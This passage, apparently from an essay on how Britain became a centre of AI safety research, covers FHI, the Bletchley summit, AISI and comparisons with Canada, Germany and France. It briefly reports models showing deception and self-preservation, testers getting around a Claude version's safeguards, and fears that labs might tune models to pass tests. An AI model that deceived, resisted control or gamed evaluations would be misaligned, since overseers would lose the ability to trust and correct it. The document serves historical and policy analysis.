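Language probably mattered more outside the laboratory. A foreigner can do machine learning in English in Berlin or Paris, but advising a ministry usually requires the national language, and so does much of daily life. A researcher's spouse may also find it harder to get a job. English would therefore have given London an advantage over Paris and Berlin, especially for governance research. Canada would have had the same advantage, so although English may well have been necessary for a centre that worked so closely with Berkeley, it can't explain why that centre was in Britain.

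Personal ties explain more than the English language does. People from the Extropians, and later from LessWrong, could get academic jobs at FHI, and because the two groups overlapped, FHI's researchers and Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI knew one another's arguments early. Canada had excellent AI researchers, but few of them belonged to this community before 2015. The ties help explain how a small Oxford institute became part of an international field, but they are hard to separate from the institute itself because they depended on Bostrom and FHI. If he had opened his institute in Toronto, many of the same visitors would presumably have gone there.

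Immigration rules began to matter much later, when they brought more people to a cluster that already existed. Nobody has suggested that they brought Bostrom or Hassabis to Britain, and London's first MATS extension took place eighteen years after FHI opened. Even in 2023, American restrictions could explain why MATS wanted a site abroad but not why it chose London, since Canada's visa rules had a better reputation than Britain's. MATS went to London because it also had DeepMind's researchers, a growing group of safety organisations and a place where fellows could work together.

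### Whether Berkeley drained people from Britain

The same ties could have held Britain back. Someone who hears about AI safety on an American-run forum, trains with an American programme and applies to an American donor may well decide to move to America. In the survey, 37% of researchers living in the United States did not expect to move to another country, compared with 23% or less in every other country. At least three-quarters of the researchers in Britain were therefore thinking seriously about leaving, many of them presumably for America.

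The British government has also had to recruit in California. In 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, and Cointelegraph's *UK AI Safety Institute ventures across the pond with new US location* reported that the institute wanted to draw on the Bay Area's technical talent. This suggests that too few of the people it needed were willing to move to London.

FHI's decline, however, had little to do with Berkeley, since Sandberg blames the faculty's hiring freeze for FHI's loss of researchers. He adds that their departures helped create a network of new non-profits, and the largest group, GovAI, stayed in Britain.

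American visa rules also kept some researchers in Britain. LISA's founders wanted to give people who could not or would not move to the Bay Area somewhere to work. Some of these people would have left if American visas had been easier to get, so part of London's recent growth depends on American policy and could be reversed if the visa system became more open. Researchers now have another reason to stay, because they can work for a Californian lab without leaving Britain. OpenAI took its first dedicated London office in 2026, and Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised on the lease, says the office will house research staff as well as sales and support.

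## The explanation from a receptive government

Another explanation is that the British government was mostly responsible. Researchers in other cities also worried about advanced AI, but in 2023 Britain became the first country to offer such researchers a large public budget and early access to the leading companies' newest models. On this view, Oxford, DeepMind and the donors had produced a research community, and the government then made Britain a centre of the field.

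Supporters of this explanation think the size and form of the British state helped. A prime minister with a majority in Parliament can set up and fund a new body within weeks. The ministries are in the same city as DeepMind and about an hour by train from Oxford and Cambridge, so an expert who knows one adviser in Downing Street can quickly reach the prime minister. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes a country less cautious than the European Union but more willing than the United States to address the risks. It was written for GovAI, so it is not a detached account.

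### Policy before ChatGPT

For most of the cluster's history, the government took little interest in catastrophic risk. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI considered the prospect of superintelligent machines but set it aside, writing that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It concentrated on biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of a few technology companies. By then FHI had been in Oxford for thirteen years and DeepMind in London for more than seven, so having the researchers nearby had evidently not been enough to persuade legislators to focus on catastrophic risk.

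The same committee did want Britain to bring countries together to discuss the ethics of AI, and proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. No summit took place that year. Boris Johnson, who became prime minister that July, told the United Nations that AI might bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but according to Ritchie and colleagues the speech did not immediately lead to any policy. His government hoped to benefit from leaving the European Union and promised technology companies "pro-innovation" regulation.

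Long-term risk entered official policy in 2021, in the UK government's *National AI Strategy*. In a short section near the end on risk, safety and long-term development, the government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. "Non-aligned" is close to the field's own term for a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended, so someone who knew the research presumably helped with the drafting. The strategy was mostly about making Britain "a global AI superpower", and its plans for regulation dealt mainly with bias, transparency and jobs.

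The next two policy papers gave even less sign of the change of direction that began only weeks after the second. In July 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology itself. A white paper in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, again promised a "pro-innovation approach". It divided responsibility for AI among existing regulators, as Rappler reported.

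### How the warnings reached Downing Street

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of interviews, traces the change to a few advisers. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street in 2019, when few people had heard of the company. He recruited scientists and technologists to work there, including the neuroscientist James Phillips. They made slow progress. Phillips was asked "What's AI?" when he warned a group of MPs in 2021 that a model could reflect somebody else's politics.

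Cummings left in 2020, but his former colleague Henry de Zoete arrived in Downing Street in 2022. He had also worked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Silicon Valley. De Zoete told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models, and he arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman played the new prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a convincing fake of Sunak's voice. Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent much of his career in Toronto, told a Cabinet Office minister that a superintelligent system might manipulate people on a huge scale.

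Sunak needed less persuading than most politicians, since he had studied at Stanford and spent time in Silicon Valley. Surprisingly few of the people in Dunn's account came from the British safety community. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, but most of the other warnings came from American companies or from Hinton. Nobody from FHI appears in this part of the account. However, many of Dunn's sources are anonymous, and advisers tend to remember their own part best.

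### April to November 2023

In April 2023 the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million of start-up funding. The taskforce was modelled on Britain's Covid vaccine unit. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after some polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He invited them to a summit in the autumn, and each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release.

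According to TIME, Sunak asked why the three men had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This is almost certainly the one-sentence statement on extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. All three signed it, but the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The Center checked names by email or personal contact before publishing them, so the men may well have signed by 24 May, and Sunak may have heard about it privately. TIME's two sources, who described the two events more than a year later, could also have conflated them.

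In either case the statement was not yet public, so the reaction to it cannot have put extinction on the agenda. But the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued on the day of the meeting, lists "existential threats" among the risks that Sunak and the three executives discussed.

About three weeks later, Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models. Nobody had yet settled what this meant. British officials first asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which would have let them study a model's inner workings. The companies refused, partly because the weights were their most valuable property and partly because other governments would then ask for them too. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake.

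They settled for testing the models on the companies' own computers, through a chat interface. Some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed to keep no logs and not to ask testers who they were. The testers kept classified information out of their questions. For example, they could ask for help with experiments on a harmless virus, because a model that gave expert advice on those could do the same for a dangerous one.

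Two investors led much of this work. Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June. Matt Clifford, who ran a company that helps people start technology businesses, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. A week after the summit, he explained the hurry to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, which it finished in the summer of 2022, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment made models more capable, but neither their makers nor the government could predict what new ones would be able to do.

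The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also commissioned a scientific report on the subject, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford argued that companies could not do all of this testing themselves, because they lacked the state's secret knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Sunak then turned the taskforce into a permanent body, AISI.

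Observers were unsure whether any of this would last. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only other G7 leader to join Sunak at Bletchley, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) suggested that British leadership might end there. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged the event a success but doubted that other countries would indulge Britain's ambitions a second time. Both pieces were about diplomacy, but for British research the summit mattered less than the institute that came out of it.

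### What AISI added to the cluster

TIME puts AISI's budget at about ten times that of the American institute founded at the same time. The ratio is rough because AISI's £100 million was start-up money, not an annual budget. That sum was still more than seven times FHI's largest grant, and unlike FHI, AISI did not need a philosophy faculty's approval to hire.

If AISI filled even half of the 215 roles it advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board, it took on at least four times as many people as DeepMind employed on AGI safety at the start of 2023, though some of the jobs were not in research. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, who would probably not have left a frontier lab for an ordinary civil service job. AISI also reports more than £15 million in grant funding for research, which lets it support people it does not employ.

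In its first year, AISI tested sixteen models, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test of Gemini Ultra found no significant risks that Google did not already know about. But in joint tests with the American institute on a version of Claude, testers could routinely get around its safeguards. AISI also released free software for testing models, which other governments and companies now use.

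Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that these tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the labs. AISI often keeps its results private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company changed a model because of them. AISI has therefore shown more clearly that a government can employ good safety researchers than that their work makes AI safer. Employing them was enough to help make Britain a centre of the field, because it gave technical researchers another reason to live in London.

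This speed only partly supports the argument about a centralised state. Dunn describes at least seven public bodies and posts competing for influence over AI policy in 2023, none with clear authority over the others. Civil servants in the new science and technology department spent months without an office, email addresses or equipment. Whitehall as a whole was no better organised than other governments. The taskforce moved quickly because the prime minister cared about it and protected it.

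### From Sunak to Burnham

Sunak lost the general election in July 2024, which tested whether the government's interest depended on him. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In office, it became more interested in what AI could do for the economy. Dunn reports that in November 2024 Hassabis told Keir Starmer's cabinet that AI could raise growth and take over much of the civil service's administrative work. Ministers, who had just learned how little money the government had, were enthusiastic.

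AISI survived the change of government under a new name. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that it would be called the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and argued that frontier models could themselves weaken national security. AISI kept working on the field's older concerns. In October 2025 a minister listed risks from autonomous systems among its subjects, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

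Ministers were less willing to give AISI legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would receive any, the government replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems (Parallel Parliament). After incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic later led to calls for tougher controls, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider compulsory testing if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He also said that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI that October as "treading a delicate path" while demands for regulation grew.

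Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has made AI safety a priority again. On 29 November AISI's directors, Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, warned him in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. De Zoete was the adviser who had arranged the briefings for Sunak's government. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

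Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He credited Sunak with founding an institute that had become "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham plans to seek an international agreement on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants humans to remain in control of AI, developers to report risks and incidents, and independent experts to check their work, perhaps from inside the labs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the government has budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give AISI's share.

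The same announcement shows how little AISI's legal position has changed. Burnham asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, which they can still decline. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. As long as access is voluntary, AISI has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, a point Irving had made to TIME almost two years earlier. If the companies stopped cooperating, AISI would keep its staff and money but lose the early access that helps to attract researchers.

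### The charge of capture

Critics attribute the government's interest to outside influence. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens (2023), a British journalism non-profit, argued that effective altruists and large technology companies had together steered the taskforce towards worrying about a distant apocalypse. In its view, the companies gained because talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm they were already doing, such as spreading disinformation and building biased systems, and helped them shut out new competitors.

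The Citizens supported this with a list of connections:

- Clifford's company had raised £130 million from investors who included two of DeepMind's founders, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.
- Paul Christiano, a researcher on the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its large grant to OpenAI, and shared a house with its executive director.
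- David Krueger, another researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from funders connected with effective altruism.
- Bengio, who was also involved, ran Mila, which had received $10 million from Google.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an article on the same investigation, says the department did not answer when asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI or how its conflict-of-interest rules worked in practice.

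The connections are real, and the department should have answered. But they are weaker evidence of capture than The Citizens suggests, because in 2023 few people knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and most of them had worked for a lab or taken money from the field's main donors. A taskforce without such ties would have had very little expertise. The government may therefore have chosen these people for what they knew, though the conflict of interest remains.

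The accusation also treats two groups with different aims as one. Many effective altruists in AI safety wanted governments to restrain the labs, which had reason to prefer voluntary agreements. Technology companies also disagreed with each other. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government's emphasis on safety was putting people off AI. If the leading companies hoped for rules that would keep out competitors, they didn't get them, because Britain introduced no licences or compulsory tests for frontier models.

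Clifford answered the complaint about distant risks when he appeared before MPs. The summit had included sessions on bias, discrimination and election interference, and he rejected the division between short-term and long-term dangers because models many times more powerful might arrive within a year. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, by Ciaran Martin, argues that the summit moved the world forward on AI safety. But campaigners were not alone in having doubts. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* gave Sunak credit for his ambition but noted criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus".

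Sunak gave the critics new material in 2025 when he became a paid adviser to Anthropic, though he said he would give the money to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, in *Business Appointment Application* (2025), found that apart from large events he had met the company only once, at the May 2023 meeting. It concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office. But it acknowledged that some of his policies might have benefited Anthropic, and it barred him from lobbying the government on the company's behalf for two years after he left office.

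The evidence that the companies influenced policy is stronger than the evidence that effective altruists captured it. The government gave up its request for model weights when the labs objected, and three prime ministers have left AISI without legal powers. TIME suggests this is because Britain wants the companies' investment and has little authority over firms based in America. That helps explain why British policy has been mild, but not why the government spent £100 million on finding faults in the companies' products, which the companies didn't need.

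### Whether researchers made the government receptive

The government's receptiveness cannot explain how the British cluster began. The taskforce was set up eighteen years after FHI, and by then GovAI and DeepMind's safety teams existed. For most of that time ministers gave the field little help or attention. Even LISA opened two months before AISI, though its founders did cite the government's interest.

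It is harder to say whether politicians came to the subject by themselves or the existing community brought them to it. If the community had been able to do this alone, it should have succeeded in 2018, when the Lords committee had access to the same arguments from Oxford. The arrival of ChatGPT, warnings from American companies and a prime minister who liked technology seem to have made the difference. Two of these could have occurred in a country with no safety researchers.

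The community's influence was partly indirect. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were willing to discuss extinction with a prime minister because people in Oxford, Berkeley and London had spent years making the idea respectable inside the labs. The British part of that community also mattered once Sunak had decided to act, because he needed people to run a testing institute and some of them were already close by. Irving came from DeepMind in London, and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance in Oxford. De Zoete joined an AI governance group at Oxford after leaving Downing Street in 2024, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*, and later returned to government at AISI.

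Without a receptive government, Britain would probably still have been the second centre. But London would have offered far fewer jobs to technical researchers who did not want to work for a company. Researchers who wanted to test unreleased models would have depended even more on the companies that made them.

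## Why Germany, France and Canada did not become comparable centres

In 2012 Canada looked like a better candidate than Britain to become the second centre of AI safety research. That year Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that most AI researchers soon adopted their method, deep learning. Yoshua Bengio led another of the world's best deep learning groups in Montreal. Researchers in both cities worked in English, and Canada's visa rules had a better reputation than Britain's.

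Germany and France had some of the right conditions too. Germany had excellent machine learning research and probably the largest community of effective altruists after America's and Britain's. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015. Yet by 2022 neither of them, nor Canada, had a cluster of safety organisations like the one around London.

### What Canada's leading researchers expected

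Canada funded deep learning long before it was popular. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets much of its money from government, helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a programme on neural networks under his direction, when most AI researchers thought the approach had failed. Bengio and the French researcher Yann LeCun both took part. In 2017 the federal government committed C$125 million to a national AI strategy, many times FHI's total funding over its first decade. The strategy was built around Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

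Hinton, who was born in England but had worked in Toronto, even helped London develop as a centre. He set up the Gatsby unit at University College London in 1998 and ran it until he returned to Canada in 2001. Legg and Hassabis met at the unit in 2009.

But the people who led Canadian AI did not expect their work to produce dangerous machines any time soon. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at the end of a conference. Hinton expected human-level AI no earlier than 2070 and put himself "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was too sweet to resist. He feared governments more than machines, and because he thought the problem was hopeless,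 he had little reason to found an institute to solve it.

Bengio was more optimistic. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him whether an AI system might start improving itself and become difficult to control. Bengio replied that nobody built AI that way. Machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in very specialised ways. "Our machines are dumb," he said. He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

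Members of LessWrong argued about this interview in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. One counted Bengio among the sceptics. Another thought this unfair, since Bengio and LeCun both believed advanced AI was far off but approved of people who studied its long-term safety. A doctoral student in Bengio's lab wrote that he had discussed the subject with him several times and that Bengio's views had shifted, as had LeCun's. A year later Bengio attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said his highlights were the economists, especially Jeffrey Sachs's talk on the effects of automation.

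*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay Bengio wrote in August 2023, is the best evidence of what he thought in these years. He had believed that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. He thought it would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so he saw little way to design safety mechanisms for it in advance. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman machines and understood the argument. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he did not change what he worked on.

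He did take other harms seriously. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022. Canada was therefore responding to the dangers of AI years before Britain's taskforce, but this work belonged to the largely separate field of AI ethics.

Sceptical professors only partly explain why Canada did not become a comparable centre. FHI opened without much interest from Oxford's philosophy faculty, and somebody could have started a similar institute in Toronto whatever Hinton and Bengio thought. But nobody did, and a young researcher in Canada who was worried about AI had no obvious employer there. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students on Hinton's winning team, went to Google and then helped found OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015.

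### David Krueger in Montreal and Cambridge

The doctoral student who defended Bengio on LessWrong was David Krueger. Six years later, another member replied to his comment on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* to ask what had changed. Krueger answered that attitudes had shifted about as fast as he had expected, or a little faster, and that the language model GPT-3 had helped.

By then he had left Canada. In 2021 he became an assistant professor at Cambridge, where he ran a research group on AI safety, and in 2023 he worked for the British government's taskforce. He returned to Montreal in 2024 as a professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila.

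Krueger's career shows that Montreal could train people for this field before it could keep them. The dates of his moves also fit the idea that Montreal lacked interest in the subject until 2023. He left while Bengio still thought the danger remote, and came back after Bengio had made it his main concern. But academics often go wherever a permanent post comes up, and Krueger might have taken the Cambridge job even if Mila had been full of safety researchers.

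### Bengio's change of mind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, because he had not expected a machine to master language so soon. GPT-4, released the following March, was visibly better at reasoning, apparently because of more computing power and more or better data rather than any new principle. Bengio had spent over two years on a method that he hoped would let neural networks reason more deliberately, so he could imagine the remaining gap in reasoning closing. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

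That spring he signed the open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Hinton went through a similar change at about the same time, and the introduction to WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* described his concerns as very serious.

This matters for the explanation from Oxford philosophy. Bengio had known the main arguments about loss of control since at least 2019 and had found them intellectually reasonable, but he acted on them only after a product led him to believe that the machines they described might arrive in his lifetime. Oxford and Berkeley had people willing to act much earlier, on the argument alone, and Canada had few. What Bengio wrote in 2023 about his earlier views may be coloured by hindsight, but it agrees closely with what he told Knight in 2016.

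Britain was the first country to draw on Bengio's work after he turned to AI safety. British civil servants ran the secretariat for the scientific report that he chaired after the Bletchley summit. The Canadian government did not open its own AI Safety Institute until November 2024, a year after AISI. It gave the institute C$50 million over five years, less than a third of AISI's initial funding. The Canadian institute pays for research through CIFAR and the National Research Council rather than employing a large staff to test models, as AISI does.

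In July 2025 Canada, home to two of the founders of deep learning, became a partner in a British-led project to fund alignment research (Government of Canada, 2025). The project offers researchers up to C$1.8 million in grants, along with computing power and access to private investors. Bengio sits on the advisory board.

### LawZero

Canada's position improved a good deal when Bengio started the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero (2025) said it was responding to evidence that the newest AI models were developing dangerous behaviour, including deception and self-preservation. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. The system would predict what is likely to happen, including whether another AI system's next action might cause harm, so that the action could be blocked.

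*Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (Zeff, 2025) reports that LawZero raised $30 million from its first donors, who included Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Three of these four had also funded research at FHI or Cambridge. They funded a safety organisation in Montreal on this scale as soon as somebody there wanted to run one, which supports the view that donors followed people. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put the initial team at more than 15 researchers, about as many as DeepMind had working on AGI safety at the start of 2023.

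Public money followed. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the federal government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer". In June, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that Mila, Amii, Vector and the Canadian AI Safety Institute would share more than C$200 million, most of it presumably for AI research in general. In September, Canada and Germany together committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, a much larger sum for safety alone. The full amount would be more than £150 million, which is more than AISI started with.

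LawZero (2026) itself says "up to", so the final sum may be smaller, and much of it will go on computing. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero plans its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C, as well as a new office in Berlin.

By late 2026, Montreal had a large academic lab with a good number of safety researchers, a well-funded non-profit and a supportive government. It is the most likely place for a third centre outside China, but it still has few independent employers. In July, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) described LawZero as a humble organisation with the feel of a start-up. Someone who leaves LawZero or Mila and wants to stay in the field does not have a dozen other safety organisations to choose from in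 the same city, as they would in London.

### Germany's effective altruists

Germany's oldest centre of machine learning is Tübingen, a small university town near Stuttgart. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems opened in the two cities in 2011, and the University of Tübingen and the newer ELLIS research institute have since joined it. In the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, Marius Hobbhahn calls the town by far the best place in Germany to learn about AI, and arguably the best in Europe. He spent eight years there and earned two bachelor's degrees and a master's before starting a doctorate, then founded Apollo Research in London.

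Unlike Canada, Germany also had an organised group of people who already cared about the long-term risks of AI. The Effective Altruism Foundation began in Basel and later moved its headquarters to Berlin. It was good at raising money. *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, its annual review, reports that in 2018 the foundation persuaded professional poker players to give about $5.2 million to charities, a third of it to charities concerned with the long-term future. The foundation also passed on some $2.5 million from German, Swiss and Dutch donors who wanted tax relief on gifts to charities in other countries.

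In early 2019 the foundation was doing its own AI safety research in Berlin. It studied what it calls s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its researchers thought that conflicts between advanced AI systems were one of the most likely sources. A powerful system might, for example, threaten to create enormous suffering to extract concessions from people or machines that wanted to prevent it. The foundation studied how such systems might make credible commitments and bargain without carrying out their threats.

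Later that year it moved its headquarters to London, and in 2020 it renamed its research group the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said it moved because it could attract and keep staff more easily in London and work with other researchers there and in Oxford.

These reasons deserve more trust than most, because the foundation's leaders gave them to donors to explain why the same work would now cost more. The foundation gave up free office space in Berlin for offices in Primrose Hill, where its staff also faced much higher living costs. It budgeted $994,000 for 2020, or about $134,000 for each full-time post. Some supporters objected, and the foundation admitted that it had explained the decision badly. It had also just studied unusually productive research groups and concluded that its own researchers ought to work closer together.

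The move took only six people out of Germany, but the loss was greater because the foundation had also organised much of the German-speaking effective altruism community. As it turned to research, it handed this work to the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups, and later said it should have managed the change more smoothly. Its Swiss parent body closed in 2025, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* describes an independent charity still in London.

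Pivotal, which trains people to work on global catastrophic risks, similarly moved its fellowship from Switzerland to London, mainly because the Swiss network of people working on those risks was small. Its organisers had learned that a fellowship does little by itself to create a new hub. It runs for only part of the year, and the fellows then go where the jobs are.

### Why Conjecture and Apollo Research chose London

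Two of London's best-known safety companies had founders with strong ties to the Continent. One was Conjecture, which began in late 2021. Its founders were Connor Leahy, who had worked for Aleph Alpha, a language model company in Heidelberg; Gabriel Alfour, who is French; and Sid Black. All three had learned about AI safety more through the internet than through any university, and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, an online volunteer group that built freely available language models, so the company could have started almost anywhere.

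The April 2022 announcement *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup* says that the company is in London but not why. Its investors were mostly American technology entrepreneurs, including Patrick and John Collison and Sam Bankman-Fried, so the founders had not chosen London for local funding. One reader was pleased to see a new alignment lab in Europe. Another asked whether staff could work remotely, saying that similar organisations were inflexible about this and that people outside San Francisco and London had nowhere to go. This reader, at least, already saw London as the obvious alternative to San Francisco, more than a year before the Bletchley summit.

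Hobbhahn and seven colleagues launched Apollo Research in the spring of 2023. *Announcing Apollo Research* does not explain the choice of London either, but the city suited the plans it describes. Apollo wanted to test the most advanced models for deception, which required good relations with the companies that built them, and DeepMind was in London. It also wanted to advise governments on rules for such tests, and the British government had announced its taskforce a few weeks earlier. Apollo also had a funding gap of $1.4 million for its first year, which gave it a reason to be near people who knew the field's donors.

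The founding team also had ties to London. Many members had worked together before, and two of them, Lee Sharkey and Beren Millidge, came from Conjecture. London's first few safety organisations made the next one easier to start. Hobbhahn's path suggests that Germany did not lack able people. He had gained much of the technical foundation for his work in Tübingen, but the city had no organisation like the one he wanted to run. By 2026 Apollo Research had about 35 staff in London and elsewhere in Europe and was opening an office in San Francisco.

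Germany had no frontier lab to keep AI safety researchers in the country. Aleph Alpha came closest, but in 2024 it stopped trying to compete with the largest American models. The government offered little encouragement either. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding European rules for the most general AI models and proposing codes of conduct instead. A year later, ten governments and institutions formed an international network of AI safety institutes. Canada and France joined as individual members, but Germany took part only through the European Union.

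Some safety work has started in Germany since then. Maksym Andriushchenko leads an AI safety group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, and the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, works on policy. LawZero, which has its headquarters in Montreal, will become a third employer when its new office opens. Its funding from the German government is the first large sum that the government has put into preventing catastrophic risks from AI.

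### France and the Paris summit

Of the three countries, France was the best placed to produce a frontier lab. Facebook's Paris laboratory attracted first-rate researchers from 2015, and Google later opened its own there. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI. In 2023 three researchers who had worked in Paris for Meta and DeepMind founded Mistral, which quickly became Europe's leading developer of language models.

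Yann LeCun, the best-known French AI researcher and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejected the main premise of AI safety. In 2023 he called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI because they learn from text without understanding the physical world and cannot really plan. He also thinks people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which humans evolved because they are social animals and which engineers have no need to build into a machine. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by improving real designs over many years. Someone who believes this will see little point in a separate field that studies the dangers of machines nobody knows how to build.

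LeCun's influence on Paris had limits, since he lived in New York and his colleagues were free to disagree with him. In 2016, LessWrong members who compared his opinion of long-term safety research with Bengio's thought the two were much the same. Their views diverged in 2023, when Bengio took ChatGPT as a warning and LeCun did not. Still, neither Meta's laboratory nor Mistral had a leader as worried about catastrophic risk as DeepMind's Shane Legg. Mistral's executives lobbied against strict European rules in autumn 2023 because they believed the costs would fall hardest on small companies trying to catch up with America.

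The EU passed those rules anyway. Since August 2025 developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, which is more than British law requires. Yet the rules have done less for research in Paris or Berlin than AISI has done for research in London. The EU officials who enforce them work mostly in Brussels, and a legal duty on companies creates few research jobs in any particular city.

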